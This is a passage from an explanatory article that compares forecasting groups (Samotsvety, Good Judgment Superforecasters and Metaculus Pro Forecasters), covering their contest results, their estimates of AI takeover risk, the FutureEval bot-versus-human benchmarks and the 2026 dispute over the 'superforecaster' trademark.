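One commenter objected that anyone can find cases where an elite group was wrong, and that a fair test would fix the questions in advance. The commenter had thought the Delta question very easy at the time, and suspected that the superforecasters had not tried hard. Another commenter, a superforecaster, agreed that superforecasters sometimes don't try hard, because nobody rewards them for researching every question in depth. The superforecaster thought Samotsvety was close to an ideal group, but said it was less diverse than Good Judgment or Metaculus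 and lacked their more sophisticated formulas for combining forecasts.

Lifland replied that there had been few forecasts to pick from. Good Judgment kept most of its forecasts private. Its public dashboard showed about five at a time, and Lifland had looked at it on only 25 to 50 days. Lifland added that if the Delta question was easy, that counted against the superforecasters, and that low effort and poor judgement could both have played a part. The first commenter largely accepted this. Lifland agreed that questions fixed in advance would be a better test and said a tournament between the groups would be exciting.

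Lack of effort is a good excuse for an individual forecaster, but that excuse matters less to someone choosing a forecast to use. A group that routinely does more research may produce more reliable forecasts even if its members are no more talented.

### Results on shared questions

The closest thing to such a tournament is Astral Codex Ten's annual contest, in which everyone gets the same questions. Samotsvety does not appear in the published results for 2022. Among that year's 508 participants, the median superforecaster beat 84% of the others, and the average forecast of 12 superforecasters reached the 97th percentile (Alexander, 2023, *Who Predicted 2022*).

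The 2023 contest had 50 questions. Its main round had about 3,300 entrants, who could spend at most five minutes on each question. Alexander (2024) compared the groups' results in *Who Predicted 2023?*.

| Forecast | Percentile among contestants |
|---|---|
| Median of 56 superforecasters | 70th |
| Manifold's prediction markets | 89th |
| Average of all participants | 95th |
| Samotsvety | 98th |
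| Metaculus | 99.5th |

The superforecasters' average beat the average of all participants but did not beat Samotsvety. One member prepared Samotsvety's entry and the others raised no objections, so this was hardly a test of the team. Legal complications kept Samotsvety out of the official contest, and Alexander received its answers later and had to trust that they dated from January like everyone else's. Someone had "previously declared" each of the 56 superforecasters to be one, usually after a tournament, so some may not have had Good Judgment's title.

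A few surprising events can change the top rankings in a 50-question contest. Five of the 15 best entrants from 2022 entered again in 2023 and averaged only the 88th percentile. Samotsvety's result is good evidence that it is among the better sources of forecasts, but its narrow lead over the superforecasters' average is much weaker evidence that it is the better of the two.

### Two elite groups on AI risk

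The ranking matters because the two groups have given very different answers about AI. Samotsvety's September 2022 forecasts combined the views of 11 members. For each question, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers, converted the rest to odds and took their geometric mean.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, asking Superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity up to 2100. Karger and colleagues published the results in 2023.

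| Group | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | AI takeover against human interests by 2100, if no catastrophe comes before such advanced AI | 25% |
| Samotsvety | Existential catastrophe from AI, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070 | 38% |
| Superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

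The 25% and 0.38% forecasts cover different outcomes, so their ratio does not mean that Samotsvety saw 66 times as much danger. An AI takeover could leave most people alive, and an existential catastrophe includes outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. The 38% forecast is also conditional on AGI arriving by 2070.

These definitions can't easily explain the whole gap. For both the 25% and the 2.13% to be right, more than nine in ten AI takeovers would have to leave at least 90% of people alive for the first five years. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the groups disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The tournament's AI experts were in between, at 12% for the catastrophe and 3% for extinction.

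Samotsvety's ties to effective altruism may explain part of the difference. Lifland calculated a takeover estimate of 14% for the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in the movement before they joined the team. If Lifland dropped the two extreme answers here too, that figure is based on three people's answers.

The groups had also prepared differently. Samotsvety spent several weekly meetings discussing a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems might seek power, and most of its forecasters had at least skimmed it. About five had some expertise in AI. Some tournament participants later complained that the tournament's discussions of AI were shallow and that it asked about too many subjects. More study should help, but spending weeks on one argument for danger may also lead people to give it too much weight.

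### Why short-range accuracy gives limited support

Both groups earned their reputations on questions that mostly resolved within months or a few years. Forecasters on such questions can often start from the rate of similar past events, and they soon learn whether they were wrong. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI takeovers, and no one can score a forecast for 2100 in time to learn from it.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes reciprocal scoring as a partial substitute on topics that "resist objective scoring". Top forecasters predict one another's judgements, which gives them a reason to think carefully about distant events, but a group that shares a mistake can still score well. The paper also says the gains in accuracy may extend only one to five years ahead.

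Forecasters with good records can still disagree widely. Samotsvety's members had all impressed the team with their forecasting, yet their estimates of the chance of an AI takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Lifland estimated 35% but said that further thought could move that figure anywhere between 10% and 90%.

Shorter-range questions about AI give some indirect evidence. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), the comparison of benchmark forecasts that put Hypermind last, ranked the tournament's superforecasters below its AI experts. Steinhardt thought the superforecasters had probably underestimated progress. This is a reason to doubt their forecasts of how fast AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to doubt their forecasts of whether advanced AI would turn against people, which is a large part of what the groups disagreed about.

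### Where members work now

Several members have made forecasting their job. Sempere later founded Sentinel, which looks for early signs of global catastrophes. Yagudin has run the research consultancy Arb, and Molly Hickman has worked as a data analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute. Samotsvety's profiles list GJ Open scores and INFER rankings for Sempere and Yagudin, but only INFER rankings for Hickman.

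Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. The project describes him as first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard.

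## Metaculus Pro Forecasters and the dispute over the name

Metaculus is a public forecasting site where anyone can answer questions on subjects from elections to nuclear risk. It pays some of its best users, the Pro Forecasters ("Pros"), to forecast for clients and to provide a human standard for testing AI. In July 2026 a blogger called the Pros superforecasters, and Good Judgment objected.

### How Metaculus chooses its Pros

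Philipp Schoenegger was one of the first Pros. He joined for a project, begun in 2022, in which Metaculus forecast 30 of the measures of human progress that the website Our World in Data tracks, some of them a century ahead. Metaculus had about two dozen Pros when he gave an interview for the Federation of American Scientists' *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*. At the time, a Pro needed a score in the top 2% of all Metaculus users, at least a year's experience and a history of explaining forecasts in writing. Users earned points for accuracy, for outperforming the rest of the community and for forecasting early.

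Schoenegger had made about 6,000 forecasts in 18 months. When asked whether that record would predict better-than-average forecasting over the next 40 years, Schoenegger said, "I honestly think we don't know yet".

In July 2026 Metaculus reported that each of its current Pros had forecast on at least 176 questions that had since resolved, and that the median Pro had forecast on more than 900. It estimated that every Pro had ranked in the top 0.1% of forecasters on the site and that the median Pro was closer to the top 0.02%.

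The top 2% was a minimum for entry, while the top 0.1% describes the people Metaculus chose. The first Pros may have ranked just as high, so these figures don't show that Metaculus has become stricter. Metaculus also did not say which ranking it used, or whether each Pro was still in the top 0.1% or had only reached it at some point.

### What clients pay for

Clients get probabilities with written reasoning, and Metaculus helps them turn vague concerns into questions with clear answers. For the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Pros forecast a season of respiratory disease and revised their forecasts as bird flu and measles spread. The CDC received their reasoning in monthly reports, and Metaculus also published it. Other Pros have worked on AI, the war in Ukraine and supply chains.

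Schoenegger said that forecasters in public tournaments are torn between helping others and winning, whereas payment gives Metaculus Pros an incentive to share what they find and write out their reasons. Schoenegger still tried to enter every forecast on the first day of one tournament, to avoid being swayed by other people's numbers.

### Small top groups against the whole crowd

Hiring a small group is only worthwhile if it adds to the forecasts that Metaculus users already make for free. Nikos Bosse, a Metaculus employee, tested this on the site's yes-or-no questions, 1,033 of which had at least 50 forecasters. For each question, Bosse ranked users by their record before it opened and formed groups of the top 5, top 10 and so on up to 30. Bosse combined each group's forecasts the way Metaculus combines everyone's, using a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and compared the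 groups' Brier scores with the full crowd's.

The top groups almost never beat the full crowd. The best five forecasters did worse than even the rest of the crowd. Top groups of 20 or more reliably beat the remaining forecasters, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. Removing the worst forecasters made the crowd slightly less accurate. The best method in most cases was Metaculus's own formula, which uses everyone's forecasts but gives more weight to people with good records, as the Good Judgment Project's formula does.

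This seems to contradict the Good Judgment Project's fourth season, when two teams of Superforecasters beat 430 ordinary forecasters. But those Superforecasters knew they were on a team and worked together. Bosse assembled the top groups afterwards from people who had forecast whenever they chose. A member might have made one forecast and never updated it, and it still counted until the question closed, while a crowd of several hundred is always adding new forecasts. One reader suggested that this could explain the whole result. The ranking also rewarded participation, not just accuracy, so it partly selected for people who forecast a lot.

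Bosse warned that Metaculus chooses its Pros differently and that paid forecasters might work harder. The test is therefore a good reason not to average the forecasts of a few people picked from a leaderboard, but it is weak evidence about a paid panel that has to keep its forecasts up to date. It also can't show whether a few experts are better value than a large crowd. Another reader pointed out that a buyer with a fixed budget may be choosing between five experts at $200 an hour and 200 people who will forecast for very little.

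### The Pros as a benchmark for AI

Since 2024 Metaculus has tested the Pros against AI bots in tournaments now called FutureEval. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes the Pros as "hand-picked" and says they forecast a subset of the questions each season.

In spring 2026, for example, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros forecast on 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot could not get into the team through luck on the shared questions. It then combined each team's forecasts on a question into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two.

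The score depends on the ratio between the probabilities that the two sides gave to what happened. If the Pros gave the outcome 80% and the bots gave it 65%, the bots score about −21. If the bots gave it 79%, they score about −1.25. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
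| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The Pros' lead over the bots was largest in the second quarter of 2025, when Metaculus found no sign that bots were catching up. By the following spring, the lead had nearly disappeared. The Pros still did better on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

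*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 93.5% of the time. The result is therefore no evidence that the Pros were better. The teams may still differ slightly, since a hundred or so questions are too few to detect a small difference.

Individual Pros held their lead for longer. Nine of the ten finished above every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. The spring result is better evidence for Metaculus's selection than a place on a leaderboard, because Metaculus had picked these people on earlier results and they then forecast new events. With 173 bots competing, a few should have finished high by luck, but nine Pros still beat them all. The spring result partly answers Schoenegger's doubt, at least over a few years.

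The Pros also seem to forecast more accurately than the site's own crowd. In May 2026, a running FutureEval leaderboard showed the best AI models approaching the accuracy of the Metaculus crowd but still well behind the Pros. Metaculus has not tested the Pros against Good Judgment's Superforecasters in these tournaments.

### The exchange of July 2026

On July 2, 2026, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best bots and the best humans were now too close to tell apart. In discussing a graph of FutureEval scores, he described the Pros as "top professional superforecasters". He also used "superforecaster" for AI systems.

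Hatch replied for Good Judgment within a week in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, which was mostly about AI. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, was the only leaderboard that compared AI with Superforecasters, but its Superforecaster forecasts were two years old and covered different questions from those newer models were answering. Hatch wanted a contest with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules, and said that the AI labs had not accepted Good Judgment's invitation.

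Hatch then said that Metaculus had good forecasters, but that "Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment Superforecasters". He described superforecasting as a "specific, research-backed, team-based process" whose value came from combining the views of a varied group of trained people. He added that people had to forecast on at least 100 questions on GJ Open before they could be considered for certification.

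Metaculus replied on July 8. It agreed that identical conditions were needed and said that FutureEval had provided them "every quarter since 2024". It also objected to the article's description of how Pros are selected, "whoever ran hottest last quarter", and gave figures on their records to rebut it. It pointed out that its least experienced Pro had more resolved questions than the 100 Hatch had cited.

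Within half an hour, Good Judgment posted an apology from Hatch. Hatch wrote that the phrase was aimed at "self-proclaimed" superforecasters whom the press celebrates after one run of successes, but that its position in the article made it look like a criticism of the Pros. By late August the phrase was no longer in the article. Hatch also praised FutureEval, but said Good Judgment wanted a different contest, between teams of Superforecasters and the top AI models.

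The apology came with a warning about the trademark. People sometimes used "Superforecaster" for anyone who claimed to forecast well, and the company had to be "vigilant about its unauthorized use". Hatch said this was harder with the media, but the company's lawyers would send a note about commercial use.

### Testing the two sides' claims

Metaculus was right about the hot streak. The Pros answered 99 questions in the spring FutureEval tournament, one of three that Metaculus holds each year. At that pace, a forecaster would need about three years to reach the median Pro's 900 questions, but only about seven months to reach the minimum of 176. Answering 176 questions therefore doesn't by itself establish the "multi-year track records" that Metaculus says it requires.

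But 176 and 100 are not comparable, because 100 is the number of questions someone must answer before Good Judgment will consider them, while 176 is the fewest answered by anyone Metaculus has already chosen. A fair comparison would be between 176 and the number answered by the least experienced Superforecaster, which neither company gave. Many Superforecasters may have answered far more than 100 questions, just as most Pros have answered far more than 176.

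Both numbers also don't measure how well the person did. By the earlier calculation, 900 questions are enough to rule out luck even if a forecaster's advantage over the crowd is fairly small, but 100 or 176 are enough only if it is large.

The percentages are just as hard to compare. How selective a percentage is depends on who else is in the ranking, so the top 0.1% is not necessarily 20 times more selective than the top 2% whom the Good Judgment Project promoted. Metaculus (2026) reports that one of its bots came 33rd in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on the site, which put it in the top 3% of 1,130 human entrants. Only 54 of those people had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and 33rd place among them was below the median. The top 2% would be about 23 people if all entrants were counted, but only one person if the ranking were limited to those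 54.

Metaculus did not give the size of the ranking behind its 0.1%, but if there are still about two dozen Pros, a single ranking would need at least 24,000 people for all of them to fit in its top 0.1%. Many of those people have presumably made only a few forecasts. The Good Judgment Project ranked trained volunteers on common questions, whereas Metaculus users choose their own, and even 900 questions is only about 8% of the more than 11,000 that have resolved on the site. These percentages therefore cannot show whether Pros or Superforecasters are more skilled.

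The project's experiments support Hatch's argument about teams, since teams did better than people working alone. Metaculus replied that it also runs teams of Pros and combines their forecasts. In FutureEval, however, the "Pro team" is a median that Metaculus calculates afterwards, not a group of people who debate a question and revise their forecasts.

The argument about teams also creates a problem for Good Judgment, because the company gives the Superforecaster title to individuals. Good Judgment later complained in *Not So Fast* that the Superforecasters in ForecastBench had worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", and that this was not how Superforecasters really forecast. If so, the title is weaker evidence than people assume for the quality of a forecast that one Superforecaster makes alone.

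The same article praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date and repeated Metaculus's statement that the Pros had led the bots "by a large margin". That was true of the results up to the second quarter of 2025, the latest that Metaculus had analysed. No season between then and spring 2026 had included a comparison with Pros, despite the claim about every quarter. Wilson (2026) did not publish the spring result until September 2, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

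### What the trademark covers

Good Judgment applied for the SUPERFORECASTER trademark in August 2015, and the US trademark office registered it on June 21, 2016. According to *SUPERFORECASTER Trademark*, it covers economic forecasting, statistical analysis, business information, "promoting the interests of professional forecasters", and training people for certification in fields such as geopolitical forecasting and tournament administration. The company dates its first use of the word to April 2012, during the government tournament. It registered a second mark, SUPERFORECASTING, in October 2018. *SUPERFORECASTING Trademark* lists similar training services.

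A trademark owner can stop competitors from selling services under a name in a way that could confuse customers, but can't control how a journalist or blogger uses the word. That is why Hatch could threaten lawyers' letters only over commercial use. Both marks are ordinary service marks. The owner of a certification mark, a separate category in US law, must certify anyone who meets the published standard and may not sell the certified service itself. Good Judgment sells forecasts and can turn down a candidate however accurate they are.

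In December 2022 the trademark office accepted a filing that makes the 2016 registration harder to challenge. A court can still cancel the registration if the public comes to see the word mainly as the name for a kind of person rather than for one company's service. "Escalator" was once a trademark and lost protection this way. Good Judgment therefore has a legal reason to object even to a compliment like Alexander's.

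### How other people use the word

Plenty of people already use "superforecaster" generically. In a job advertisement titled *Superforecaster*, Handshake offers $140 to $245 an hour for forecasting work that includes evaluating AI forecasts. The company asks for "elite superforecasters", especially people affiliated with the Good Judgment Project, the Swift Centre, the RAND Forecasting Initiative or the International Institute of Forecasters, an academic society. INFER had paid its Pros $20 to $25 an hour, so forecasters have good reason to want the label.

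AI companies use the word too. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) defines superforecasters as "the small group of people who consistently outpredict everyone else". Two months before the dispute, Metaculus's review of AI forecasting had similarly explained "superforecasters" as "top forecasters on a forecasting platform". By that definition, Alexander's description of the Pros was correct. Other writers have applied the word to Hypermind's crowd and to Samotsvety.

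### The case for and against reserving it

The best reason to reserve the word "superforecaster" is that claims about AI now depend on its meaning. In the same month as Alexander's post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters. The institute called its benchmark the only one to compare AI with human superforecasters, which would be false if Metaculus's Pros counted. The two posts used the same word for different groups, who had answered different questions in different years under different scoring rules. The Pros answered new questions each season, while ForecastBench relied on Superforecasters' forecasts from July 2024. A claim that AI has matched superforecasters could therefore refer to either group, and the evidence is different for each.

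Clients have a similar interest. The published research on Superforecasters covers the people the Good Judgment Project selected, and a consultant who adopts the name after one good season gains credibility from research on other people, so Hatch's complaint about self-proclaimed superforecasters is fair.

The argument for using "superforecaster" more broadly is that the research describes a kind of person as well as a company's staff. The project found that some people consistently forecast much better than others, and there is no reason to think all of them signed up with Good Judgment. Someone with 900 resolved questions on Metaculus may be as good as most Superforecasters and still have no right to advertise under the name. English has no other common word for such a person, and the company that controls this one makes money from its scarcity.

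The Superforecaster title is also less closely tied to the original research now that Good Judgment no longer promotes people by a fixed score cutoff. Today's Superforecasters may be just as good as the people selected in 2011–2015, but a study of that earlier group can't establish that.

Good Judgment has a strong case against competitors who sell forecasts under its name, but a weak one against anyone else. Writers can avoid most of the confusion by saying which group they mean. Alexander, for example, could have called the Pros "Metaculus's top forecasters" without losing any meaning. Good Judgment's plans may make "Superforecasting" harder to defend as the name of a process built on teams of trained people. In the article that began the dispute, Hatch announced that the company was building "AI-powered Superforecasting®" tools.
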